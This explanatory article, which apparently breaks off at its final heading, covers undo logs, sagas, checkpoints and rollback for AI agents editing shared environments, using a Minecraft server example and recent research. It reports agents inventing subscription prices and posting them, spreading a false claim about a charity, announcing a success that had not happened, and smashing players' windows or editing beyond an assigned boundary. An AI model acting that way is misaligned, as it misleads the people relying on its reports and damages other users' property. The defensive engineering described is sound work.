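# Undo logs, protected regions and edit rate limits for AI agents in shared environments

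## Agents that edit a world other people use

Undo logs, protected regions and edit rate limits are safeguards against lasting damage in shared environments, which both AI agents and people can change. A shared environment may be a game world, a wiki, a code repository, a company database or a warehouse floor. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as editing a file or sending an email, whereas a chatbot would draft the text and leave the rest to its user. An undo log, or revert journal, records each change with enough information to undo it. A protected region is a part of the environment that technical barriers keep the agent from changing. In physical space, it is called a geofence. A rate limit caps how many changes, or how much change, an agent may make in a given time.

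### How an agent changes things

Most agents today are built around a large language model, which on its own produces only text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term scaffolding for the tools that developers add, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model. A tool is a function the model can call. To change a cell in a spreadsheet, the model writes a request with the cell and the new value. The surrounding software, often called the harness, runs or refuses the request and returns the result as text for the model's next step. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise describes the model as proposing an action and the harness as setting the conditions under which the proposal changes anything. An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent or its environment, can therefore put a safeguard outside the model,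 where it holds even if the model misreads its instructions.

Agents increasingly have tools that alter things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on an outside environment. The share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein could not observe whether anyone called the tools after downloading them, so the figures describe what people equip agents to do more than what agents have done. The rise came mostly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools matter for safety because they let an agent change whatever its account can reach, whereas a narrower tool might only let it add rows to a table.

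### What other users add to the problem

In a shared environment, other people read an agent's wrong edit, rely on it and add to it, whereas a wrong edit in a private folder usually stays there until its owner finds it. The person harmed may not be the one who gave the agent its task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent incidents, has a category for errors that nobody notices before they affect later actions or other people. Because an agent works in a sequence of steps, someone could in principle intervene partway, but in the incidents behind the taxonomy nobody did so in time.

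In one run from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their own errors, an agent opened a banking application and left it at step 14, having viewed some investments but none of the seven automatic payments listed on another page. It later wrote a list of four subscriptions with made-up prices, saved the list as a document at step 54, and copied it into a public post at step 63. The failure first became identifiable at step 64, when the post was already public. By then the screenshot from step 14 was no longer among the 20 that the agent could see, so it could not look back at its mistake.

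One agent's error can spread through other agents. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents share a chat and documents. The agents had built a web page for checking who qualifies for benefits, and the charity Heifer International sent back a rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the page was useful, wrote that into memory as something to include in all future outreach, and eventually told prospective users that the charity's teams were using the page to verify more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The Village is a field site without controls, so it cannot show how often this happens. In this case, correcting the first note late would have done little, because by then the claim was in other agents' memories and in messages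 to strangers.

Some software already treats the agent as one editor among several. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) presents an editing program in which a person and a model revise the same project and share one history for inspection and undo. In each of its main trials, however, the model worked unattended for a single turn on a finished edit. How errors accumulate when a person and an agent take turns for a long time has not been measured.

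### A building agent on a public Minecraft server

Minecraft is a convenient running example because its world consists of cubic blocks, one metre to a side, which players dig out and put down. A server is a computer that keeps one such world running for many players, including those who have logged off. Suppose the operator of a public server lets in an agent, and a player asks it to build a market hall on an empty plot. Another player, who is asleep, owns the oak house beside the plot, which has glass windows and a chest of logs.

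People already connect language models to Minecraft, sometimes with little protection. The notes to one small project, Glama's *Minecraft MCP Bot*, warn that the model has full control of its character, including destructive actions, and that the bot is unsafe for public servers.

A *state change* is any difference that an action makes to the environment. For example, an agent might lay its foundation one block too far over and replace an oak plank in the neighbour's wall with stone. A revert journal saves the prior value of that position, which is what was there immediately before the change, in this case an oak plank.

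An *inverse action* restores the exact state that existed before another action. Here that means removing the stone and putting an oak plank in the same position. This works as long as the mistake had no further consequences. If the plank had been holding back lava, the house might have burned, and replacing the plank would not restore the house.

A *compensating action* makes up for an earlier action without restoring the exact state. For example, an agent that took the neighbour's logs and burned them in a furnace cannot restore them, but it can leave coal of equal worth in the chest. The idea comes from databases. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) allows for compensation ranging from traditional undo to special-purpose remedies for a single application. Among current agent designs, *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message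 sent after a mistaken notification.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the whole state, or a defined part of it, at one moment. If the server copies the world to disk at noon, that copy is a checkpoint. Returning the world to it is a rollback. A rollback at half past twelve would mend the wall and refill the chest, but it would also erase everything other players had built since noon. Microsoft's *Compensating transaction*, a guide for software developers, also warns that restoring the original state can overwrite changes made by other running copies of an application. Selective undo is more precise because it reverses chosen changes and keeps later changes by others.

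An *external effect* is a consequence outside the system that keeps the journal. For example, if the agent announces in the game's chat that the oak house is abandoned, the operator can delete the message, but a player who has already read it may still act on it. *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents, classifies such cases as "agent-reversible", meaning that an undo restores the agent's earlier state but cannot take back anything that outsiders saw in the meantime.

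*Can You Undo It?* (2026) turns distinctions like these into labels that software can read before an agent acts: exact restoration, compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. Such labels are hard to get right because, as the lava behind the plank suggests, the same command can have results that are easy to reverse in one place and hard to reverse in another. The command to dig out one block is identical in an empty field and in a neighbour's wall, and how much of the result anyone can reverse depends only on the surroundings.

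### Four agents finish the game

In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu of Google DeepMind reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that they had placed four agents in a newly generated world with the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. Nobody assigned the agents roles or wrote game logic for them. The server log recorded the dragon's defeat 27 hours and 14 minutes after the first program.

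The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs, without using pixels or keystrokes. A program might, for instance, walk the player to certain coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, ran each program, and the agent then received text listing the player's position, health and belongings, or an error. The team wrote 2,783 programs before the win, an average of one every 35 seconds for more than a day. Of these, 22% ended in an error, and the players died 605 times. The agents also changed parts of the world by lighting a portal in a village, bridging a lava lake, and building shelters and pillars.

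The agents also passed work to each other. Nineteen minutes in, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix appeared in 655 programs, and all four agents used it. A faulty helper could have spread the same way. One agent's program also announced a success that had not happened, and the agent retracted the claim two minutes later.

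The server stored every program with its output and logged chat and deaths. It also saved a checkpoint of the world every five minutes and restarted from the latest one after a failure. The stored programs fall short of a revert journal, because an order to mine all the iron within 16 blocks records what the agent attempted but not what stood at each position before. A fifth agent watched for cheating, and the researchers could pause or stop the run from a live dashboard, though they never needed to.

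All of this took place in a sandboxed world that was closed to outsiders and contained none of their property. The village belonged to no player, and a restart erased only the team's own progress. The agents' instructions permitted any means within the rules of survival mode, and on an unprotected public server those rules let a player dismantle a neighbour's house for its planks. Faldor and colleagues also describe only one run, on Easy difficulty. The run is good evidence that agents can change a world competently for a whole day, but it doesn't show how they would treat neighbours.

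There is less evidence about harm to other users, and it is older. *AI trying to play Minecraft*, a forum post by Micael, reproduces an X post by repligate about Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a server with human players. When the players asked for gold, the model left holes in the landscape that people fell into, and it smashed the windows of their house to get in and out. This is an anecdote about a long-superseded model, but it shows how an agent can cause damage as a by-product of doing what people asked.

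In *Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations*, Andrzejewski tested whether an agent would stay within a boundary. The agent, running on models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generation, had to fill a box of 100 by 100 by 320 blocks with diamond without changing anything outside it. It could issue server commands, one of which changes up to 32,768 blocks at once, so about a hundred of these could fill the box. In early trials, some commands had effects outside the box. Human players could talk to the agent while it worked, but it had moved on to another subtask before they could identify a problem. After Andrzejewski narrowed the instructions and added a second model to check the agent's actions periodically, all five final attempts succeeded, compared with none of the first five. Newer models probably keep to a written boundary better, but one command can still change an area many times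 the size of a house before a person can react.

### Four safeguards and three questions

Operators have four ways to deal with such damage. They can log the agent's changes and undo the bad ones afterwards. They can set protected regions, so that the agent cannot alter any block of the oak house. They can limit the agent's edit rate, so that a mistake stays small in the minutes before someone notices it. They can also require the agent to ask a person before it makes a change, or at least before it makes one that nobody could undo.

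In practice operators combine these, but they disagree about which to rely on most. Asking first is the most cautious choice and the first to become impractical as agents speed up. A person who had to approve every program in the Gemini run would have faced a decision every 35 seconds for more than a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends that deployers choose a mix of oversight according to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. *Can You Undo It?* is stricter about reversibility, and holds that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. It requires the relevant prior state, the authority to restore it, a verified way to restore it, protection for later work, and a boundary that keeps out irreversible external effects.

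How far an operator can safely rely on undo, rather than on other safeguards, depends on three things. The first is what an undo can restore, since it is easier to put a plank back in a wall than to reverse the effects of an announcement. The second is whether the undo preserves other people's later work. The neighbour may wake, for example, mistake the stone for a gift and build a new roof on it. The third is whether anyone notices the damage in time. The detection delay is the time between a harmful change and its discovery. *Can You Undo It?* lists five conditions, but none covers this delay. Yet agents have already deleted live company databases, as Stein notes, and on the Minecraft server other players can keep building on the mistake while the owner of the oak house sleeps.

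## Letting the agent act and undoing its mistakes

An operator who relies on undo lets the agent work without asking, checks the outcome, and reverses whatever went wrong. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the main case for running language-model agents this way. When it came out in April, people usually checked what a model had written before running it, which the paper calls "pre-facto validation". *GoEX* proposes "post-facto validation" instead, in which the GoEX harness, which the paper calls a runtime, carries out the action and a person then decides whether to keep or reverse the result.

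### Why check afterwards

An agent's mistakes can be easier to see after it acts, because much of what it proposes is code, which is hard to understand. A program for the market hall might contain a line that fills everything between two sets of coordinates with stone. To judge that line in advance, the player who ordered the hall would have to work out where the coordinates are and what is already there. After the hall is built, the player can walk around it and see that stone has replaced part of the neighbour's wall.

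A person who approves actions in advance also has to consider every one, including the harmless ones. If they review the finished work instead, they can inspect it once and spend further effort only on the mistakes.

Patil and colleagues expected undo to remain necessary even with better models and tighter isolation. They thought training was promising but doubted that it would eliminate unintended actions, partly because the real-world effects of an action are hard to predict. A sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, contains useful changes as well as errors, and users want the agent to work on their actual files and accounts. A program can also stay inside its sandbox and still do something the user never meant. If some errors will reach the real environment anyway, it makes sense to make them easy to reverse.

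Some actions can't be undone, and for these GoEX falls back on damage confinement, which limits in advance how much harm the agent could do. For example, nobody can unsend an email once a short time has passed, so a user might let the agent read mail but not send it. The limit depends on how much risk the user accepts. Someone may tolerate a pizza going to the wrong address but still not want the agent to have access to their bank account. The 2024 implementation set limits crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and giving the agent credentials for that service only.

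The undo was the weaker part of the design. For web services, GoEX looked up the reversal in a table of known pairs of actions and reversals. If it found no match, it asked the model to write a reversal and recorded whether it worked, so the model could be "wrong at most once" about each. In a shared environment, one mistake may be enough to destroy somebody else's work. Even a correct pair can do damage if the details are wrong. Deleting a message reverses sending one, but if the delete command takes a number of messages, a wrong number can remove other people's messages too. Developers who needed a guarantee could fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to actions whose reversal they vouched for.

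Patil and colleagues admitted that their preference was partly philosophical. They wrote that it is better to taste a cake than to check its recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check the process. A hall is mostly like the cake, because anyone who looks can see its faults. The list of subscriptions with made-up prices, from the banking run described earlier, is like the audit report, because a reader who saw only the list would have had no reason to doubt it. *GoEX* reports no trial of how often people catch errors after the fact, so its central claim rests on argument and on the known difficulty of reading code.

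Agents have since begun to work for a day or more without approval, which strengthens the point about attention. Later work also relies less on a model to figure out how to undo a step after the fact. SagaLLM (2025) defines a compensating action for each step before the agent takes it.

### What a journal entry holds

A revert journal records what was there before each change, which a model writing an undo afterwards might otherwise have to guess. The entry for the neighbour's wall would include who made the change (the agent's account), when, where (the block's position), the prior value (an oak plank), the new value (stone) and the inverse action (put an oak plank at that position).

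Position and prior value are enough to restore a block. The account and time let an administrator separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. With the new value, someone can reapply the change if the undo was a mistake, and software can check that the agent's block is still there before replacing it. The inverse action seems redundant for a block, but for other changes it includes information that the values don't. To reverse a hotel booking, for instance, the agent needs the confirmation number and the hotel's cancellation procedure.

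Database log entries contain less information. *Transactions* (Roy, 2019), a set of lecture slides from Duke University, describes an undo log in which each entry records a transaction, the item it changed and the item's former value. A transaction is a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. In slides from Harvard University, each entry must hold both the old and the new value, because a database may also have to repeat changes that a crash wiped out.

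An agent's journal is more useful if it also labels each entry with its task. Patil and colleagues suggested that agents identify their sessions to the services they use, so that a service could roll back everything under one transaction number. An administrator could then undo a bridge that the agent built badly on Tuesday and keep the market hall it built on Monday.

### Why the entry comes first

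The software must save the entry to permanent storage before it makes the change, because the computer may crash between the two steps. Suppose the server saves the entry for the oak plank and then loses power before placing the stone. When an administrator later undoes the change, the server puts an oak plank where one already stands, which does no harm. If the server instead placed the stone first and crashed before saving the entry, the journal would have no record that the wall had changed or of what belonged there.

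Roy works through the cases for a transaction that doubles two numbers, A and B, both equal to 8. The database must write the entries "A was 8" and "B was 8" to the log on disk before it writes either new value to disk. After both new values are on disk, it adds a mark to the log that the transaction is complete. If a crash comes when only A has changed, the database restarts, reads the log backwards and finds no completion mark. It sets B to 8, which changes nothing, and A back to 8. If the crash comes before the log entries reach the disk, A and B can't have changed there yet, so the database has nothing to repair.

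A second crash, in the middle of the repair, is also harmless because undo is idempotent, according to slides from the University at Buffalo, so doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. This is true of restoring saved values but not of every inverse action. Setting A to 8 twice still gives 8, but halving 16 twice gives 4 instead of 8. A journal that stores inverse actions therefore needs to record which ones have already run.

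SQLite, a widely used database, follows the same rule. It copies the original content of every page it is about to change into a file called the rollback journal, forces that file onto permanent storage, and only then changes the database. If the power fails partway through, the next program to open the database finds the leftover journal and copies the old pages back. If nothing fails, SQLite deletes the journal, and that deletion makes the transaction final.

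An operator who borrows this design for an agent has to keep the log entries after an edit finishes, because an agent can complete an edit successfully and still be wrong. Database recovery mainly repairs work that a crash or a cancellation interrupted. In 1990, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* pointed out that standard recovery had no way to undo a transaction committed "erroneously", meaning one where the system detected no problem at the time and the reason to regret it emerged later. The stone in the neighbour's wall is such a case, so its entry has to last for as long as people may take to notice the mistake.

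Saving the prior value before an edit matters because that value may exist nowhere else. Doubling a number has an inverse, halving, but placing stone has none, because the position ends up as stone whether it held an oak plank, glass or air. A model could guess oak from the surrounding planks, but it could not guess what was in a chest. Operators also can't rely on the agent's memory, as the banking run showed.

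### Undoing in reverse order

A journal can hold all the right values and still produce the wrong result if the software applies them in the wrong order. Suppose an agent changes one block from stone to glass, and then from glass to gold. The journal has two entries:

| Entry | Prior value | New value | Inverse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | glass | put back stone |
| 2 | glass | gold | put back glass |

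Undoing the latest entry first turns the gold into glass and then into stone, which is what the block was originally. Undoing entry 1 first turns the gold into stone and then into glass, so the block isn't restored.

The same holds for any number of changes. If a block passes through the values v0, v1, …, vn, the journal saves v0 up to vn−1. Restoring them in reverse order ends at v0, the original value, while restoring them in forward order ends at vn−1, the last value before the final change. Both orders give the same result after a single change, so a programmer who tests the undo by editing each block once will not discover that forward order is wrong. Roy asks students whether undo still works if a transaction changes A from 8 to 16 and then to 24. It does, because the database reads the log backwards and sets A to 16 and then to 8.

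Repeated changes to one position are common. In Minecraft's survival mode, a player replacing a plank with stone must first dig out the plank, which leaves air, and then place the stone. Restoring the saved values in the order they were recorded would put back the plank and then replace it with air, leaving a hole in the neighbour's wall.

Order can also matter between positions. If the agent took a torch off the wall and then removed the plank behind it, an undo in forward order would try to put the torch back before the plank that supports it. Keeping only the oldest prior value for each position is therefore less safe than keeping the full log. When undoing everything an agent did, the software could still give each block the right value if nobody else had edited it in between, but it would no longer have the full sequence to guide the order of repairs. An administrator could also no longer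 undo just the last step.

### How Minecraft servers undo changes

Server administrators had these tools before they had language-model agents. Many use CoreProtect, an add-on that records changes to blocks and containers and other events, such as chat messages. According to CoreProtect's *API Version 12*, the data for a log event includes the user, location, type of action and material.

An administrator usually begins with a lookup, which lists matching events without changing anything. CoreProtect's *Commands* describes filters for user, time, radius, action type and material. For the market hall, an administrator standing beside the oak house could look up all blocks that the agent had placed or broken in the last hour within 20 blocks. If the list looks right, the administrator runs the rollback command with the same filters, which amounts to selective undo because it reverts only the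 matching events. The guide *CoreProtect rollback* explains that the command essentially repeats the lookup and reverses each event found, as long as the administrator has not moved or changed the filters.

According to CoreProtect, a rollback without a stated radius covers only the ten blocks around the administrator, while a lookup without one covers the whole server. An administrator who leaves out the radius may see a complete list of the damage and then repair only part of it. It is safest to state the radius for both commands.

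Administrators can also preview a rollback. According to Wiki-Mine's anonymous guide *CoreProtect*, only the administrator sees the repaired world in the preview, and can then apply or cancel the rollback. Another command reverses a mistaken rollback. FroobWorld Wiki's *Server guide/Rollbacks* requires staff to do a lookup before every rollback and warns them not to revert the builds of a player who was only helping someone. It also tells them always to name a user. A command without a user reverts everything that anyone did in the chosen area and time, which on a busy server could include innocent players' work.

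Filtering by user can miss changes that an action sets off indirectly. CoreProtect records changes caused by fire and explosions under special names such as "#fire" and "#tnt". If the agent set the oak house alight, an administrator who searched only under the agent's name could miss the burned walls and would have to select "#fire" as well. The record is more helpful for containers. Supercraft, a hosting company, says a rollback can restore stolen items, so an administrator could refill the neighbour's chest even after the agent had burned the wooden logs taken from it. The agent could not do this through ordinary play, because the server has to create new logs to replace the burned ones.

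CoreProtect appears to relax the rule that the log entry is written before the change is made. According to Wiki-Mine, it queues events in memory and writes them to its database in batches so that logging does not slow the game. CoreProtect's own documentation also mentions a queue, which administrators can pause. A crash could therefore destroy the most recent entries while the changed blocks survive. This may be a reasonable trade for a game server, where crashes are rare and a few unlogged blocks do little harm, but it would be a poor one for a company's customer records.

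### Sagas

CoreProtect can put back a block because it can write any block anywhere. An agent that books travel can't edit the airline's database directly and can only ask for a cancellation. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to undo a series of steps like that booking.

They wanted to solve the problems caused by long transactions. A database usually locks the items a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so one that takes hours delays any others that need those items. A long transaction is also more likely to end in deadlock, where two transactions each wait for something the other holds. In one analysis they cite, the frequency of deadlock grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so doubling the size makes deadlock sixteen times as frequent.

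A saga splits the long transaction into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step takes effect at once and releases its locks. Each also has a compensating action, C1 for T1, C2 for T2 and so on. The system guarantees one of two outcomes:

- T1, T2, …, Tn, in which every step succeeds; or
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, for some j from 0 to n − 1, in which the saga stops after step j and the system compensates for the completed steps, latest first.

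If a five-step saga fails during its fourth step, the database rolls back that step and then undoes the third, second and first steps by running their compensating transactions, C3, C2 and C1.

Compensation reverses the effect of an action rather than restoring a saved value. Garcia-Molina and Salem explained the difference with airline seats. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations and a saga adds one, making 41. Another customer then books, making 42. If the saga now fails and the system restores the old value of 40, it erases the other customer's reservation from the count. Subtracting one gives the correct count, 41. When many people change the same number, the journal should record the amount of each change as well as the prior value.

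Sagas also need a journal, in which the system records each command before acting on it, along with the name of the compensating action and any details that action will need. The code for the compensating action must also survive a crash. An agent that books a hotel should therefore store the confirmation number and the cancellation method at the time of booking.

If the system stores a save-point, which is a copy of the running program's state, it can recover from a failed step by compensating only back to that point and continuing from there. With a save-point after T1 and a crash after T2, the sequence becomes T1, T2, C2, T2, T3 and so on. An agent on a day-long task might then repeat ten minutes of work, whereas a full reversal would discard everything since the morning.

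The compensating action can itself fail, for example because of a bug. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed providing an alternative version of the action or calling in a programmer. They called relying on a programmer inelegant but practical, because an interrupted saga holds no locks, so other users can keep working during the repair. However, those users can also see and act on the saga's results before the system reverses them.

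Garcia-Molina and Salem gave two more pieces of advice that suit agents well. When a saga's steps run in parallel, as the work of a team of agents does, the system should stop every process in the saga before compensating for anything. Otherwise one agent might go on building the market hall while the software took it down. They also recommended recording intermediate results. If a saga withdraws money in one step and deposits it two steps later, an auditor who looks in between will find money missing, unless the database lists it as funds in transit. An agent could likewise record the materials it has taken from a chest somewhere other users can see, rather than only in its own memory.

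They also recognised that some actions are hard or impossible to compensate for. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. A second letter can explain that the first was a mistake, and a message to the bank can stop payment on a printed cheque, though they thought it better not to need either.

### SagaLLM and language-model agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applied the idea to teams of language-model agents. As in sagas, each step is paired with a compensating action, and the compensating actions run in reverse order. The paper's main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with five bookings: the flight out, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and the flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the system can cancel the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight out, in that order.

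SagaLLM adds a map of which steps depend on which others, so it can compensate only for the bookings that a failure affects. A change to the train, for example, might not affect the Berlin hotel booking. SagaLLM also records the model's reasons for each decision. If a flight is delayed and the hotel has no room for the new dates, an agent can use the stored preferences to find another hotel.

SagaLLM also assigns separate agents to check outputs against the original constraints, and a failed check can trigger compensation. A classic saga starts compensating when a program crashes or gives up, but an agent may book the wrong dates without causing an error. Chang and Geng justify the checks partly by citing Gödel's incompleteness theorems, but these concern what formal systems can prove and have little bearing on whether a model notices a wrong date. They argue more convincingly that a model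 is poorly placed to notice that it has broken a constraint it has lost track of.

They are less careful about what compensation achieves. In their formal description, they promise that the system returns to its original state if a series of steps fails. But they compensate for a flight booking by cancelling it "with applicable fees", which leaves the traveller with less money. Garcia-Molina and Salem had made the weaker and more accurate claim that compensation need not restore the earlier state.

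Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM in March 2025 on scheduling puzzles, using models that are now long out of date. In one puzzle, several friends have to reach a wedding by 3:00 pm, and at 1:00 pm an accident triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1 changed a past event when it made a new plan: it had one friend, Pat, set off for the airport at about 1:00 pm, although under the original plan Pat had already been there at 12:40. An unalterable log of completed actions guards against this error. An agent that is about to undo something also needs such a log, because it must know what it has actually done. However, OpenAI's o1 produced a workable schedule without SagaLLM, and the puzzles didn't involve real bookings or cancellations, so they are better evidence for keeping a reliable record than for the compensating actions themselves.

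### Journals and checkpoints compared

An operator can also save checkpoints of the whole state instead of logging each edit. The two methods differ in storage use, precision and speed of recovery.

A journal grows with the number of changes, while a checkpoint grows with the size of whatever it copies. Building a market hall of 2,000 blocks adds a few thousand journal entries whatever the size of the world, but a full checkpoint also copies all the terrain that hasn't changed. If the Gemini team's server had kept all its five-minute checkpoints, it would have had about 327 by the time the dragon died. Over a long period, though, a journal can become larger than a checkpoint. An agent that changes one block a thousand times adds a thousand entries to the journal, while a checkpoint still holds one value for that block. Operators therefore delete old entries, which reduces how far back they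 can undo mistakes. In CoreProtect, an administrator inside the game can delete only entries more than 30 days old, but the server's console can delete any more than 24 hours old.

The journal is clearly more precise than checkpoints because it can undo some edits and keep the rest. Wiki-Mine notes that without an add-on such as CoreProtect, a Minecraft server keeps no history of edits, so administrators have to restore the map from a backup. Frequent checkpoints reduce the loss of other players' later work only if someone notices the damage quickly. If the neighbour first sees the broken wall the next morning, restoring a checkpoint from before the damage erases a night's work, however many checkpoints the server has saved since.

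How long an undo takes depends on how many changes it has to reverse. Reversing a hundred log entries is quick, but reversing millions may take longer than restoring a saved copy of the world. Other users may also have to wait. E-Maj, a tool that logs changes to database tables and can reverse them, locks the affected tables during a rollback so nobody else can change them. It can estimate beforehand how long the rollback will take, which helps an administrator schedule it for a quiet hour.

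GoEX offered users two ways to undo an agent's database changes. Versioning holds the agent's transaction open until the user accepts or rejects the result. This guarantees that the undo will work, but other users may have to wait for the decision. Reversal applies the change at once and uses a later operation to undo it if the user rejects it. Other users can carry on, but the undo works only if that operation is correct. When an agent works all day and a reviewer checks its changes in the evening, holding a transaction open is hardly practical. Reversal suits them better, provided the undo restores saved values instead of relying on a model to infer them.

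Many operators will want both a journal and checkpoints, because a checkpoint can undo changes that never reached the journal, such as those in CoreProtect's queue when the server crashes. The server can also return to the last checkpoint before the agent's mistake and then repeat everyone else's logged changes in their original order. This requires each journal entry to include the new value, and it works cleanly only where nobody has built on what the agent did.

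## Rollback in current AI agents and what tests of it show

Agents built since 2025 mostly use rollback to return to a state from before a mistake and try another approach. The same mechanism could restore other people's work, such as a neighbour's wall, but researchers have mainly measured how many tasks the agents finish.

### STRATUS and its rule against making things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, which run as many small programs across many machines. The agents change the system without waiting for an engineer's approval, so a bad repair could turn a partial failure into a complete outage.

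Two of its four agents detect and diagnose faults and have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes repairs, and an undo agent reverses the ones that fail. An ordinary program schedules the agents and never lets the two that can make changes run at the same time.

For each change, STRATUS adds an entry to a stack, recording the command, the thing it changed and that thing's earlier state. Changes must be undone in reverse order, so the undo agent starts with the latest entry and restores each saved state, making no judgements of its own. Kubernetes, the underlying platform, makes this easier. Engineers give Kubernetes a description of the system they want, such as three copies of a certain program, and it adjusts the running system to match. To undo a change, STRATUS gives Kubernetes the old description. STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For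 instance, if the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to a backup volume.

Chen and colleagues call their rule for when to undo "transactional no-regression". It depends on a measure of how badly the system is doing:

μ(s) = w1·|A| + w2·|V| + w3·|L|

Here |A| is the number of alerts, |V| is the number of broken service agreements, |L| is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe.

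The mitigation agent records the severity, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If it is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent restores the earlier state. The comparison is made only at the end of an attempt because many good repairs briefly raise the severity. In one example, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the changes stay. In another, a bad program version raises it from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

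Since no attempt ends worse than it began, the severity after any number of attempts can't exceed the initial severity. The proof assumes that every undo is exact, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is hard when a change affects an application's own data or outside systems. The guarantee also covers only the state between attempts, so while the severity stood at 30, customers would have had worse service than before the agent stepped in. A repair that lost a customer's data without setting off an alert would also pass the test.

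Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks in which agents repair deliberately broken cloud systems. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it solved 9 of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems (69.2%), while the best of three other agents on the same model solved 46.2%. In ITBench it solved 9 of 18 (50%), compared with 9.2% for that benchmark's own agent. It was also slower and more expensive, averaging 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem in AIOpsLab, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the runner-up.

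The ITBench result is weak evidence for rollback. In eight of the problems, the injected fault disappeared when the agent restarted the failing programs, and a restart would not cure a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. The AIOpsLab result is more informative, because Chen and colleagues also ran STRATUS there without some of its parts:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved (of 13) | Average time | Average cost |
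|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 s | $0.16 |
| Retry without undoing the last attempt | 3 | 1,222 s | $0.93 |
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 812 s | $0.88 |

Retrying without undo took the longest, cost the most and solved only one more problem than a single attempt. Failed repairs apparently left damage that made the next repair harder. This is good evidence that undo contributed to the gain beyond what retrying alone achieved, although the test covered only 13 problems and the model dates from 2024. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, recommends safety rules that allow rollback of agents' actions, and cites only STRATUS in support.

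### AgentRewind restores the agent's memory too

Rolling back only the files can confuse an agent, because its context (the text the model receives at each step) still includes the undone edits, their results and the conclusions the agent drew. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves and restores the files and the context together.

AgentRewind saves the agent's context and workspace files together as one checkpoint at each call to the model. An agent that thinks it is stuck can request a list of up to 80 earlier points, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note to the context. It reads everything before that point from a log instead of running it again.

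Zhuang and colleagues also built a benchmark, MettleBench, with 82 engineering assignments. Each has 5 to 12 hidden requirements, which a program checks in order. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it failed, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row.

They compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. The agent could continue from where it was, restart from scratch with a record of its earlier failures, or continue while a small safety model vetted every action in advance. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs with two OpenAI models:

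| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. The share of tasks solved was 83.1% with AgentRewind, 78.7% with continuing and 70.8% with restarting.

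One task shows where the advantage comes from. The agent had to repair an astronomy software library and catalogue a set of images without changing six deliberately broken files among them. Under two of the strategies, it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent that continued made new broken files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent that restarted recovered the originals each time but lost its library repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept its repairs, used the right setting and met every requirement.

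A partial rollback could be worse than no rollback. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but left the files as they were, GPT-5.4 solved 43.9% of the tasks, compared with 62.2% when it continued without a rollback. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%. Restoring both but leaving out the note gave 51.2%, perhaps because the agent repeated mistakes that were no longer in its context.

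These results give little information about the time and computation required, because Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps, running time or the amount of text the models processed. The agent also had a checker that reported, after every submission, whether something was still wrong. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to recognise that it is stuck, but a public Minecraft server has no program that reports a misplaced block in somebody's wall.

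### Carrying a lesson back

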